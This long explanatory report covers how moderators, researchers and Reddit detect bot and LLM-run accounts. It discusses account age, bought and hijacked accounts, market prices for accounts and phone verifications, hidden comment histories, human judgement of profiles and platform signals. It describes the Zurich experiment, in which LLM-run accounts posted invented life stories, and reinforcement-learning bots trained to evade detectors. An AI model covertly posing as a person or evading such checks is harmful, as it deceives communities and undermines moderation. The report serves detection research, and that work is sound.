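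Elmas and colleagues conclude that the survivors mostly belonged to real people before someone hijacked them. Only 33 owners, under 4% of the group, tweeted that their accounts had been hijacked, but people who had abandoned their accounts would have had no reason to complain. The timing also suggests central control, since 379 of the accounts were active on 25 August 2017 and only 17 the next day. These accounts were bots for about six months but existed for much longer, so labeling one a bot or a human without giving dates is wrong for part of its history.

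The share of posts that were retweets did separate the bots from the humans. It was at least 80% for 86% of the bots and 9% of the humans, a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. Elmas and colleagues warn that a rule based on this share would still misclassify thousands of real fans. It would also miss an LLM-run account that writes its own comments.

### What accounts cost

In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* announced an index of the cost of getting a fake account past a phone check. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive one. The index tracks daily prices for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the journal article behind it. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of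 $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

*Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) collected 38,253 advertisements from 11 marketplaces for existing social media accounts between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, and it varied widely by platform.

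| Platform | Phone check for a new account, average | Existing account, median asking price | Followers advertised, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0.10 | $17 | 3,077 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | $298 | 26,998 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $755 | 20,807 |

Buyers of existing accounts mostly pay for an audience. Age seems to matter less, since more than 70% of the accounts whose profiles Beluri and colleagues could examine were under about three and a half years old. An operator who only wants to comment on Reddit doesn't need followers, so they could probably pay less than these prices.

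Beluri and colleagues did not cover Reddit, and reliable figures for it are lacking. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article in a small online outlet, gives one seller's asking prices on 2 November 2026: about 9 cents for a new account and 56 cents for one registered in 2022. The article doesn't show whether the accounts worked or how much karma they had. Prices also vary widely between sellers. One asked 20 cents for a comment from an old account, while another asked $9.99 in a price list from September 2026.

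### Suspected bots on Reddit

Floam's thesis cites a bot hunter's rule of thumb that many suspicious Reddit accounts are about 90 days old and few are older than a year. Floam did not measure this. The rule describes the accounts that bot hunters notice, many of which Reddit soon removes. Like the one-day median lifetime of Twitter's suspended spammers, it leaves out accounts that went undetected.

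Floam compared a sample from bot hunters' list of 4,844 suspected bots with accounts that had recently posted in subreddits about places, universities and hobbies, assuming that most of these accounts were human. A decision tree that used creation date, karma and the numbers of posts and comments was 78% accurate. It caught 71% of the suspected bots and flagged 15% of the presumed humans, a likelihood ratio of just under 5. At those rates, if 5% of accounts were bots, about one in five flagged accounts would be a bot. Creation date and post karma were the two most important features.

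The bot hunters had used age and karma when choosing accounts for the list, so the test partly measures whether the classifier agrees with them. Reddit's later actions offer a more independent check. Of the 3,048 accounts that were still active when Floam first looked them up, only 1,771 were active 60 days later. Reddit had shadow-banned or suspended the rest, which suggests that the list contained many real offenders, although bot hunters also report accounts to Reddit and may have prompted some of the removals. The 1,771 could be people the bot hunters wrongly suspected or bots that Reddit missed.

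### The knife forums

Older accounts are harder to interpret. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* (2026), Vijeh searched six knife subreddits for signs that companies were paying for recommendations. Vijeh listed the expected signs, including young accounts and hidden or wiped histories, and then picked out the 49 accounts that most persistently named one brand (5% of the accounts with at least ten comments).

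These 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where someone was asking what to buy. When Vijeh shuffled the account names among the mentions 1,000 times to estimate chance, their share was 7.9%. But their full Reddit histories went back 4.5 years on average and covered 66 subreddits, the same as a comparison group.

Enthusiasts would be expected to have ordinary histories like those of the 49, but such histories would also have helped any paid posters among them pass as genuine. Vijeh points out that a devoted fan or a company's employee posting in their spare time would leave the same pattern, and nobody knows which of the accounts, if any, were inauthentic. Other researchers can't check the comparison of histories because Vijeh is keeping the usernames private.

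### Whether the price still deters

Even a low price per account can discourage abuse on a large scale, but this effect, like that of a minimum account age, shrinks when each account lasts longer. If an operator wants to post 100,000 comments from accounts that cost 56 cents each, and moderators ban every account after its first comment, the accounts cost $56,000. The Zurich team's 34 accounts, including those that Reddit caught early, averaged about 52 comments each. At that rate the operator would need about 1,900 accounts, which would cost less than $1,100.

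The price of old accounts hardly matters to an operator who needs only a dozen for a local election or a product launch. Bans seem to affect some commercial operations. 404 Media reported on a service that used AI to promote products from a pool of existing accounts. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service's creator had shown as examples, but those were the easiest to find because the creator had advertised them.

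Platforms can also make accounts more expensive. The Cambridge researchers found that a WhatsApp verification cost $1.02 on average, ten times as much as one for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that stricter vetting may explain the higher prices for messaging apps, and WhatsApp said it screens users with "technical and behavioral signals" as well as phone numbers. Demand may explain part of the gap, since WhatsApp prices rose by an average of 15% in the month before national elections, when the researchers suspect influence campaigns were buying accounts. The researchers also think expensive SIM cards reduce abuse, but they did not measure abuse.

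### Looking for a sudden change

Katyal conceded that sleeper bots and bought accounts defeat age features, and suggested looking for a sudden change in an account's behaviour. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer had already tried something similar in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020), looking for accounts that had taken on a new identity or purpose and concealed the old one. They used an archive of 1% of all tweets from 2011 to 2020, which included snapshots of the posters' profiles, so a program could compare an account's details before and after it changed its username. The program flagged about 106,000 accounts as possibly repurposed.

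About 32% of the repurposed accounts had deleted tweets around the time of the change, compared with 5% of accounts that had changed their username for other reasons. Accounts from state-backed campaigns had often been dormant for a long time beforehand.

The program was very accurate on those state-backed accounts but much less so on popular ones. Different versions wrongly flagged between 35% and 55% of the popular accounts that had not been repurposed. One version caught 93% of the repurposed accounts and wrongly flagged 37% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. Its precision was 92% because roughly four in five of the test accounts had been repurposed. The error rate would be much lower among ordinary users, since all of the test accounts had changed their names and descriptions heavily. Human annotators were unsure or disagreed about 46% of the 2,500 popular accounts they examined.

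Followers may stay even when an account's name and content obviously change. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) tracked YouTube channels by an identifier that stays the same when the name and videos change. They estimate that 0.25% of about 1.4 million channels took on a new identity within three months in early 2025. Among channels that had been on sale and then changed identity, 53% spread content on subjects that YouTube regulates, such as finance and politics, often without penalty. These channels tended to gain subscribers after the change.

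Such a change is harder to detect on Reddit, where users can't rename their accounts, so moderators can't start from a username change as Elmas and colleagues did. They would have to compare old comments with new ones, if the old ones are still visible. People also change for innocent reasons. Someone may come back to Reddit after three years with a new job and a baby, or start arguing about politics during an election. Before moderators rely on sudden changes, researchers need to measure how often the method flags people like these.

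### Accounts that a model ran from the start

An account that one model has run since it opened has no change of owner to detect, and its style can stay consistent. An account that has posted ChatGPT's writing since the program's release would be four years old by December 2026. A detector that looks for sudden changes would probably be less likely to flag it than the returning parent. The 13 Zurich accounts that escaped Reddit's early bans are the closest documented case, but they ran for only four months.

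An operator can also change an account's purpose gradually. Elmas and colleagues found 43 Russian troll accounts that began as politically neutral personal profiles and later took up political causes. The researchers did not count these accounts as repurposed because each kept the same persona.

How much a change detector helps therefore depends on how many LLM-run accounts were bought or stolen. Suppose it flags 90% of those and 5% of all other accounts, whether human or run by a model from the start. The table shows the results if LLM-run accounts make up 5% of the population.

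| Share of LLM-run accounts that were bought or stolen | Recall | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 18 | 49% |
| 50% | 48% | 9.5 | 33% |
| 10% | 14% | 2.7 | 12% |

Nobody has measured that share, and a good detector would lower it by giving operators a reason to start their own accounts. Those accounts would still take time to age, so someone who wants to influence an election next month has to use a new account or get an old one from somebody else.

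## Hidden and deleted comment histories on Reddit

Moderators need to see an account's old comments to check for sudden changes in its behaviour or contradictions in its life story. On 3 June 2025 Reddit began letting users hide their posts and comments from their profile pages. Some moderators now treat a hidden profile as suspicious in itself, although people have many ordinary reasons for hiding or deleting what they wrote.

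### What users can hide

Reddit's "Content and activity" setting lets users show all their posts and comments on their profile, hide them all, or choose which subreddits' posts and comments appear. Neowin's *You can now hide your Reddit posts and comments from your profile* notes that the setting works by community, so users can't hide one comment while leaving their others in the same subreddit visible.

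Hiding comments removes them only from the profile page. They stay in their original threads under the same username. Reddit's announcement, excerpted in beSpacific's *Curate Your Reddit Profile Content with New Controls*, gives the example of a regular in r/confessions who wants to keep those posts inside that subreddit. The profile still shows a summary of karma, account age, total contributions and active communities. According to Neowin, the summary reflects the user's choices, so parts of it may omit hidden activity.

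A subreddit's moderators can see a person's full history, even if it is hidden from other visitors, for 28 days after that person posts or comments there, messages the moderators or asks to join a private subreddit, according to a Reddit rule quoted by Social Media Today. Each new interaction presumably restarts the period, so the moderators would always be able to see the history of someone who comments there every week. Users get similar temporary access to the history of anyone who replies to a post on their own profile.

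Reddit does not seem to have changed these rules since. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Reddit's changelogs for March and for May to October 2026, lists no change to the setting or to the 28-day period. The changelogs also show that bugs can make a profile look empty. In May, Reddit fixed a bug in its iPhone app that kept some users' posts from loading until the visitor opened the comments tab. In June, it fixed a bug in its Android app that showed some moderators an empty page for users who had posted recently.

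### The dispute with moderators

PPC Land describes a discussion on r/ModSupport, where moderators raise problems with Reddit's staff. (It dates the discussion to January 2025, which must be wrong because the setting did not exist yet.) A moderator who tracks spam complained that bot farms were hiding their profiles to avoid detection. These accounts often move on to similar subreddits with looser moderation. The moderator would ask the moderators there to report the accounts, but a hidden profile doesn't show which subreddits to contact. Others said 28 days was too short for investigating campaigns that run across several communities. Open profiles had helped them spot accounts that resumed posting after a long silence or posted in odd combinations of subreddits.

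A Reddit administrator replied that moderators can see all of an account's content for 28 days after it interacts with their community. The administrator added that people can still report rule-breaking content, and that "it is likely our systems will detect them proactively too."

This answers the complaint for a moderator judging an account that has just commented, because the moderator can see its hidden history. It doesn't help moderators track accounts over time or across subreddits. If a moderator bans an account on the day it first posts and hears nothing more from it, the moderator loses access to its hidden history four weeks later, when the account may be active elsewhere. Moderators also can't see the hidden history of an account that is promoting something in a neighbouring subreddit but hasn't yet reached theirs. For those cases, Reddit is asking moderators to trust its own detection,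 which can use hidden content and information that no moderator has.

The moderator's proposal to let only accounts at least a year old hide their histories would probably do little. It would add less than 50 cents to the cost of an account, based on one seller's asking prices reported by Novaknown. An operator could also leave the profile open for the first year. The rule would also stop new human users from hiding their histories, including those who opened an account to escape a harasser.

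One other moderator had already stopped interacting with anyone whose whole profile was hidden, and another was permanently banning users with hidden profiles who broke a rule.

### Thin histories

Newcomers and quiet readers, whom Botometer often mistook for bots, have thin histories, and so do people who use throwaway accounts. Reddit users have long opened these accounts to discuss things they don't want linked to their usual names. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, cite earlier research that found 96.3% of throwaways were used three times or fewer.

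Moderators can't rely on the username to recognise a throwaway. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) cites a study of posts by people who described their account as a throwaway. Only 40.8% of those posts came from accounts with "throwaway" in the username.

Moderators may still learn something about an account's conduct from a thin history. Guo and Caine compared moderation logs from 340 subreddits with posts and comments that moderators had left up, and found that moderators were more likely to remove posts and comments from throwaway accounts than from other accounts. They attribute this to throwaways breaking more rules, since moderators seemed to treat both kinds of account alike. But rule-breaking doesn't show that an LLM runs a throwaway, because people also open throwaways to insult others.

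### Hidden histories

Harassment is the best-documented reason for using the new setting, though the evidence comes from one person. In the r/ModSupport discussion, a moderator of queer subreddits said that large numbers of users had tried to dox them (uncover and publish their identity) and that some had followed them into unrelated subreddits to cause trouble. An open profile makes this easy because it lists everywhere a person posts.

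Since June 2025, Reddit users who worry about others looking through their profiles have been able to hide their posts instead of deleting them. Before then, Reagle interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts from advice subreddits, and one motive was that somebody might "see it on my Reddit profile". One person Reagle approached for an interview asked whether Reagle was "stalking" people's message histories. Fear that an employer will find the account is another plausible reason to hide or delete posts, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is on Reddit.

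### Wiped histories

Reddit users often delete their own posts. Reagle found that users had deleted about 48% of the March 2022 posts in three large advice subreddits, 32% in subreddits about mental health and addiction, and 20% in technology subreddits. Most deletions came within a day or a week of posting. *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit*, by Vargo, Hopp and Masullo, found that users had deleted 23.8% of a sample of 1,092,286 posts made in 100 of the most active subreddits in 2021 and 2022. Both studies counted posts, not users, so they don't show how many users have deleted their whole history.

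People delete posts mostly for mundane reasons. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), a survey about social media in general, over 80% of participants had deleted at least one post. Of the 156 who had, 64% said a post had become irrelevant, about half had wanted to correct spelling or facts, and 15% had removed something that was embarrassing or had led to controversy or harassment. Some people delete posts habitually. In an online discussion titled *how do you feel about social media archiving tools such as pushshift*, a user describes opening a new account every year or so and overwriting old posts to keep a small online footprint, so that user's accounts would always be new and partly blank.

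Vargo and colleagues found that users were more likely to delete their own posts if they contained attacks on people's identity, such as racist remarks. Some of these users may have regretted the post and others may have been hiding it from moderators, but neither motive suggests automation.

In 2023, many long-standing users had another reason to delete their comments. That April, Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, the channel through which other programs read its data, partly to stop companies from training language models on it. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), the price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests, which made Apollo, an independent Reddit app with about 900,000 daily users, too expensive to run. Morris (2023), in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, counted nearly 7,200 subreddits that moderators had closed in protest by the morning of 12 June.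 Some users overwrote or deleted years of comments before leaving, though nobody seems to have counted how many did. Anyone who did this and later came back has an old account with almost nothing in it, as does an operator who buys an aged account and clears it.

### The chance that a hidden profile belongs to a bot

A hidden comment history is evidence of automation only if bots hide theirs more often than humans do. Neither rate appears to have been published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of bots and 20% of humans hide their histories, and that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots. Then 150 bots and 1,900 humans have hidden histories, so a hidden history raises the probability that an account is a bot from 5% to about 7%. A moderator who already thought the probability was 50% would raise it only to 60%.

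The result depends heavily on the two rates, as the table shows for the same 5% prevalence.

| Bots that hide | Humans that hide | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bot if hidden | Chance of a bot if visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 7% | 4% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 39% | 2% |
| 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 3% | 7% |

The third row is probably close to what people mean when they call a hidden profile a giveaway. It applies only where few humans hide their histories, which seems unlikely to be true everywhere, given how many posts people delete. The last row could describe a support forum where half the members hide their histories. There, a hidden profile would be slight evidence that the account belongs to a human.

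An account that posts the same link in forty subreddits benefits from hiding its history, but an operator who has built up or bought a convincing history wants people to see it. Vijeh found a company that advertises weeks of preparation for each account before the account mentions a brand, and hiding the history would waste much of that work. Hidden histories may therefore be common among crude spammers and rare among the LLM-run accounts that are hardest to identify by other means.

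The nearest measurement for wiped histories comes from Twitter, where Elmas and colleagues found that repurposed accounts were about six times as likely as other renamed accounts to have deleted tweets around the time of the change. But a repurposed account is not necessarily a bot. Applying the ratio also requires knowing when the change happened, and a visitor to a Reddit profile usually doesn't know that.

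### Losing the means to check

Hiding probably matters more because it stops visitors from checking any other suspicion. Suppose a subreddit member reads an odd comment and thinks there is a 20% chance that a bot wrote it. Reading the account's history might, again with invented numbers, raise further doubts about 80% of bots and 10% of humans. The probability would rise to 67% if it did and fall to 5% if it didn't. If the profile is hidden, the member can't read the history and is left at about 27%, using the rates in the table's first row, which is too low to justify an accusation but too high to dismiss the suspicion.

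Someone has to read many of an account's comments together to notice the patterns that might have exposed the Zurich accounts, such as never returning to a discussion, or the changes in behaviour that Katyal suggested looking for. A member who can't see an account's history can still report a comment to the moderators, who can read the rest of the history if the account has interacted with their subreddit in the past 28 days.

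Moderators have no such advantage with a deleted history, because their 28-day access covers only what still exists. They once had Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit posts that researchers also used. According to *On TheoryOfReddit*, a blog post on Reddit's decision to cut off the archive's access, one stated reason was that Pushshift kept posts after their authors had deleted them and was slow to act on removal requests. Reagle reports that the backlog of requests once exceeded a year. Losing the archive therefore also protected people who had deleted posts for good reasons.

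Reddit data will soon be even harder for outsiders to collect. According to changelogs reproduced by Releasebot, Reddit will end its remaining public API access in March 2027 and move apps and bots to its own platform to reduce scraping and automated abuse.

Someone wrongly suspected because of a hidden comment history can make it visible again if they give up the privacy they wanted, but someone who deleted theirs can't easily restore it. The operator of an LLM-run account can also unhide its history, and whether that would persuade anyone depends on how well people can tell an LLM's comments from a human's.

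## How well people judge accounts from their profiles

People were poor judges of accounts even before language models could write the posts. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) proposed having crowds of people look for fake accounts, and assumed that an attentive user was still very hard to fool. In 2017, paid workers failed to recognise most of the newer bots on Twitter.

### Crowd workers and social spambots

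In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues paid 247 people on a crowdsourcing site to label 4,428 Twitter accounts as spambots or genuine. The researchers already knew the correct label for each account. The genuine accounts belonged to people who had replied to a question from the team. The traditional spambots repeatedly tweeted job offers. The social spambots mixed promotion with harmless tweets, and one group of them also had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers.

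At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided. The table leaves out 142 accounts that disappeared during the test. The last two columns compare each kind of bot with the genuine accounts.

| Accounts | Judged | Called spambots | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 5% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 (91%) | 11 | 38% |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 328 (24%) | 3 | 13% |
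| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 110 (8%) | | |

The average for social spambots combines groups with very different detection rates. Workers recognised 51% of the accounts that advertised Amazon products, but only 8% of those that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. They also called 8% of genuine accounts spambots, so they did no better than chance at telling the political group from genuine accounts.

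Cresci and colleagues found the political bots by comparing accounts with one another. The bots all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. The social spambots as a group also had an unusual distribution of creation dates, although a worker would have learned little from a single date.

The workers had some disadvantages that a moderator wouldn't have. They earned two cents per account, which gave them little reason to scroll through old tweets, and they came from 42 countries, so many probably couldn't read Italian. But the researchers counted only workers who had correctly answered 70% of a set of easy test questions. These included traditional spambots, which may have raised the 91% figure.

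### Political disagreement

People's own opinions also affect how they judge a profile. Wischnewski's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Misinformation on social media*, includes "Disagree? You Must be a Bot!", an experiment run with three colleagues. In July 2020, 151 Americans looked at 24 invented Twitter profiles, half Democratic and half Republican, with ten posts each. The team varied the timing and content of the posts and the profile picture to make some profiles look like bots, some like humans and some ambiguous. Participants rated each profile from 0 (bot) to 100 (human).

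| Profile designed to look | Average rating if it shared the participant's politics | Average rating if it opposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Like a bot | 39.7 | 31.6 |
| Ambiguous | 57.4 | 52.4 |
| Human | 76.6 | 70.4 |

Political disagreement lowered the rating by five to eight points, even for profiles the team had expected to be too obvious for this to matter. Participants still rated the human profiles well above the bot profiles, so the bias would mostly affect borderline cases.

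When the team controlled for age, media use and knowledge of bots, the effect disappeared overall but remained among people who spent more time on social media or had heard of social bots before. The overall effect may have disappeared partly as a statistical artefact, because this kind of model estimates the effect for someone whose age is zero unless researchers centre control variables on their averages. Wischnewski suggests that experienced users may call an account a bot to express disagreement, without necessarily believing it.

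A small American sample cannot establish Wischnewski's claim, quoted by the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), that the results apply to other countries and to all aspects of life where people disagree. A larger experiment does support the basic finding. In *Not our kind of crowd!*, Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025) asked 619 people to tell human profiles from bots and found that participants' partisan leanings explained systematic errors.

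Accusations in real arguments are a worse guide to how well people recognise bots than ratings in an experiment, because the accuser may only want to insult someone. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) covers about nine million English-language accusations made on Twitter between 2007 and 2022. Until 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" included "software" and "script". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and most accusations came up in arguments about subjects such as elections and vaccines.

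The team also obtained Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused. The correlation between an account's score and its number of accusers was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards, so in the later period the number of accusers was almost useless for predicting the score. Botometer is a weak test of whether an account is a bot, and the sample probably understates how often accusers were right, because any bots that Twitter had removed would be missing from it. In more than a third of direct accusations, the original tweet or account was no longer available.

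### People and algorithms against adaptive bots

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, compared how well people and software detected bots that changed their behaviour to avoid being caught. A program controlled the bots using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. It trained on simulated users, gaining points when its bots won followers or shifted people's opinions and losing points when a detector suspended a bot. It could make a bot post, like, follow or stay quiet, or activate one from a reserve. The program therefore learned to evade software that examined behaviour, not people who read the posts.

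The experiment ran for five days on a social network built for research, with 80 bots and 225 human accounts. The bots promoted opinions on four subjects, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part. They could see posts, profiles, likes and follows as on an ordinary site. In a daily survey they listed the accounts they suspected of being bots, but the survey didn't record which cues had prompted their suspicions. The accounts were presumably all new, so age can't have helped.

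Participants reported 42 of the bots and 35 of the humans at least once, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Bots made up 47% of the accounts with one report, 63% of those with two and 86% of the seven accounts with four. The other 38 bots received no reports.

The team then combined the reports, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate, and compared the result with several detectors.

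| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 51% | 0.58 |
| BotBuster, a detector trained on *TwiBot-20* | 56% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Best single detector after training on accounts from the experiment | 71% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Several retrained detectors combined | 83% | 68% | 0.75 |
| The same detectors combined with people's reports | 87% | 68% | 0.76 |

Two other detectors trained on older data had a higher F1 than people, but only because they labeled nearly every account a bot. People and the detectors tended to flag different accounts, so combining them looked promising.

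Adding people's reports to the combined detectors worked slightly better than the other methods. At these rates, it would have kept about three human accounts from being wrongly flagged and caught no more bots. The F1 of 0.80 reported for another way of combining them is inconsistent with its precision and recall, both about 74%, because an F1 can't be higher than both.

All of these results probably overstate accuracy in practice. The precision figures imply a test sample with about as many bots as humans, although bots were only 26% of accounts on the site. If only 5% of accounts were bots, the best combination's precision would fall from 87% to about 25%. The retrained detectors had also learned from correctly labelled accounts in the same experiment, and people's reports were weighted by how accurate they had turned out to be. Someone facing a new campaign would have neither those labels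 nor that record of accuracy.

Experience on Reddit didn't seem to help. Participants who used the site had an average F1 of 0.28, against 0.54 for those who didn't, although the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was also unusual in that most of the active participants reported having a master's degree or higher. They scored 0.07 on average, compared with 0.54 for the 14 people with less education. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that educated people looked for outdated signs of bots, but careless answers seem at least as likely an explanation.

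### What Reddit moderators looked for in 2023

Moderators know their communities far better than recruits know an experimental site. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The interviews are now mainly historical evidence, because the moderators were describing the output of much weaker models.

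Twelve of the 15 moderators relied on the content itself, such as set phrases or a habit of repeating the same point. Six considered the account, including its past behaviour and any sudden change in writing style. Four said that signs of older kinds of bot could still be useful. A moderator of r/Zelda named account age and history, which had exposed spam accounts before ChatGPT. Four noticed comments that didn't fit their subreddit's usual style, and four noticed factual mistakes that an expert would not make.

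Some moderators were already worried about karma. A moderator of r/news described a campaign that used accounts with karma built up through automated comments, and thought language models would be especially good at writing such comments. The moderator said they caught the obvious cases, but that "there has to be a lot that we're missing". Other moderators generally thought their methods worked for the time being but expected them to fail as models improved. Nobody tested either belief, and Lloyd and colleagues say they did not check how accurate the moderators' cues were.

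Two of the moderators came from r/changemyview, and the researchers recorded both as having a low level of concern. The Zurich accounts began posting there more than a year later, and according to the team that ran them, no user ever suggested that AI might be involved.

Later research suggests that moderators' tools have not improved much. Lloyd and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), found that moderators often still lacked reliable automated tools and depended on community rules of thumb and laborious review. The 2026 paper studies a subreddit where members work out together whether media are AI-generated.

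### People who recognise AI text

Some readers are much better than crowd workers at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired annotators to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by people or by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training, and they did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text to disguise it.

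That is strong evidence that AI writing still had recognisable features in early 2025, but it doesn't show that one moderator could recognise a two-line comment. The result came from five people voting on whole articles, and a short comment contains far fewer clues. Alex Reinhart, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, told WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that ChatGPT had used the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. Most 30-word comments would not contain that word or any other word that ChatGPT overuses, whoever wrote them. Reinhart also found that some of these habits had faded in newer versions.

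Dawkins and colleagues tested privately adapted models on short posts and found that these models made detection harder for both people and software. Two of the moderators interviewed in 2023 said their detection tools were least reliable on short texts, and one said a tool had flagged every poem.

A long comment history might partly solve the problem. The Zurich accounts' median comment was 226 words, so five comments of that length are about as long as an article. If the profile is visible, an experienced reader who knows what AI writing looks like might do nearly as well as Russell's annotators after reading all five. Recognising AI text also wouldn't show whether a person or an LLM runs the account. Three of the 2023 moderators mentioned people who used AI to improve their English.

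### A person accused a dozen times

Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user, has had to defend herself against people who think a chatbot writes her comments. WHYY found roughly a dozen such exchanges on her profile over five months, and some of the accusations turned into harassment. The first accusation came after she wrote about three paragraphs in reply to a question about mental health, opening and closing with encouragement, as she had learned to do when counselling people.

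Campbell's accusers rarely gave reasons. She thinks they were reacting to the quality of her writing, which she had worked on since childhood because she struggled to communicate in other ways. She has since stopped using em dashes and begun adding deliberate mistakes. This may reduce the accusations, but it also makes her recent comments differ from her older ones, and a sudden change of style is one of the signs moderators look for.

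### Bans without feedback

Moderators rarely find out whether a ban was right. A wrongly banned person may protest or just leave, while a bot's operator can also protest and have a language model write the appeal. When moderators never suspect an account, they have no decision to learn from.

This can make a poor rule look excellent. In the invented community of 1,000 accounts, the original rule flagged 40 bots and 95 humans. Suppose the moderator bans all 135, a tenth of the wrongly banned people appeal, and the moderator believes half of them. The moderator would then reverse about five bans. Anyone who counted the remaining bans as correct would conclude that the rule was right 96% of the time, when its precision was 30%.

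The accounts a moderator remembers as bots all have the traits that got them banned. If the moderator bans accounts for being new, nearly every "known bot" will be new, and the next new account will look more suspicious. Labels that researchers assign from profiles have the same weakness.

The adaptive-bot experiment suggests that people learn little without feedback. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but nobody told them whether their reports were correct. After a first day on which all five reports were wrong, their performance stayed about the same for the other four days. The experiment had no group that received feedback, so it can't show that feedback would have helped. La Gatta and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a quiz called Spot the Troll made players better at telling real accounts from inauthentic ones.

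Some moderators seek feedback by talking to the user. One from r/changemyview told Lloyd and colleagues that the team always tried this before relying on a detection tool. A conversation may clear up an honest misunderstanding, such as when a newcomer didn't know that the subreddit banned AI text. It is less useful against an operator who is willing to lie, as when the Zurich accounts posted invented life stories.

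## Reddit's own checks on suspicious accounts

A moderator who suspects an account can read its comments and question its owner. Reddit can also examine data that profile pages don't show, such as the network the account connects from, its email address, its votes and user reports against it. Better-written comments don't directly change any of this data, so language models have probably reduced Reddit's ability to detect suspicious accounts less than they have reduced its users' ability.

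### What the platform can see

Reddit doesn't publish a list of the signals it uses, but it accidentally revealed some of them in 2021. According to *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026), a fault exposed the notes that Reddit's spam filter attached to removed comments. lyra, who moderated a few small subreddits at the time, used a Reddit app that normally marked these removals "Auto". For about an hour, the app showed the filter's reasons instead, and lyra took screenshots.

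The example lyra prints has joke usernames, so its values are not evidence about real accounts, but it shows what kinds of information a note contained.

| Kind of signal | In the removal note | Visible to a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | Account age and karma | Yes |
| Text | A score for how much the comment resembled spam | The comment, but not the score |
| Other users' reactions | Number of reports | Reports in the moderator's own subreddit |
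| Sign-up | Email provider | No |
| Connection | Internet provider, browser, language settings and technical traits of the connection | No |

The note gave the reason for removal as potential spam from an "unproved user". This suggests the filter was stricter with accounts that had no track record. That would fit the Zurich experiment, in which Reddit removed 21 accounts within two weeks, as Ho reported, and apparently none later. But the note doesn't show how much age or karma counted, and a log can include facts that played no part in the decision. The notes also predate ChatGPT, and Reddit has changed its systems since.

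Connection data can make a weak signal useful. Suppose an account's age is only twice as common among bots as among humans, as in the invented community after LLM-run accounts had replaced most of the old bots. If 5% of accounts are bots, an account of that age has about a 10% chance of being one. Reddit might also see that the account shares several connection traits with recently banned accounts. If this is 20 times as common among bots, and the two signals are independent, the probability rises to 68%. A moderator, who can't see connection data, would still estimate 10%. The figure of 20 is invented, and the real one would be lower wherever many people share a connection, as in a university residence.

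Reddit can also act before an account has any history. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the company as saying that it looks at signals "right when an account is created". A new account has no age, karma or comments, so Reddit must use other data to tell bots from people at that point.

### When Reddit asks for proof of a person

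On 25 March 2026 Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, announced that Reddit would ask some suspicious accounts to confirm that a person was running them. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), Huffman also promised to make suspected bots easier to report and introduced an "App" label for accounts that use permitted automation. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit asked developers to register these accounts and planned to show the label on the accounts' profiles from 31 March. Anyone running a bot that poses as a person has an obvious reason not to register it, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing label.

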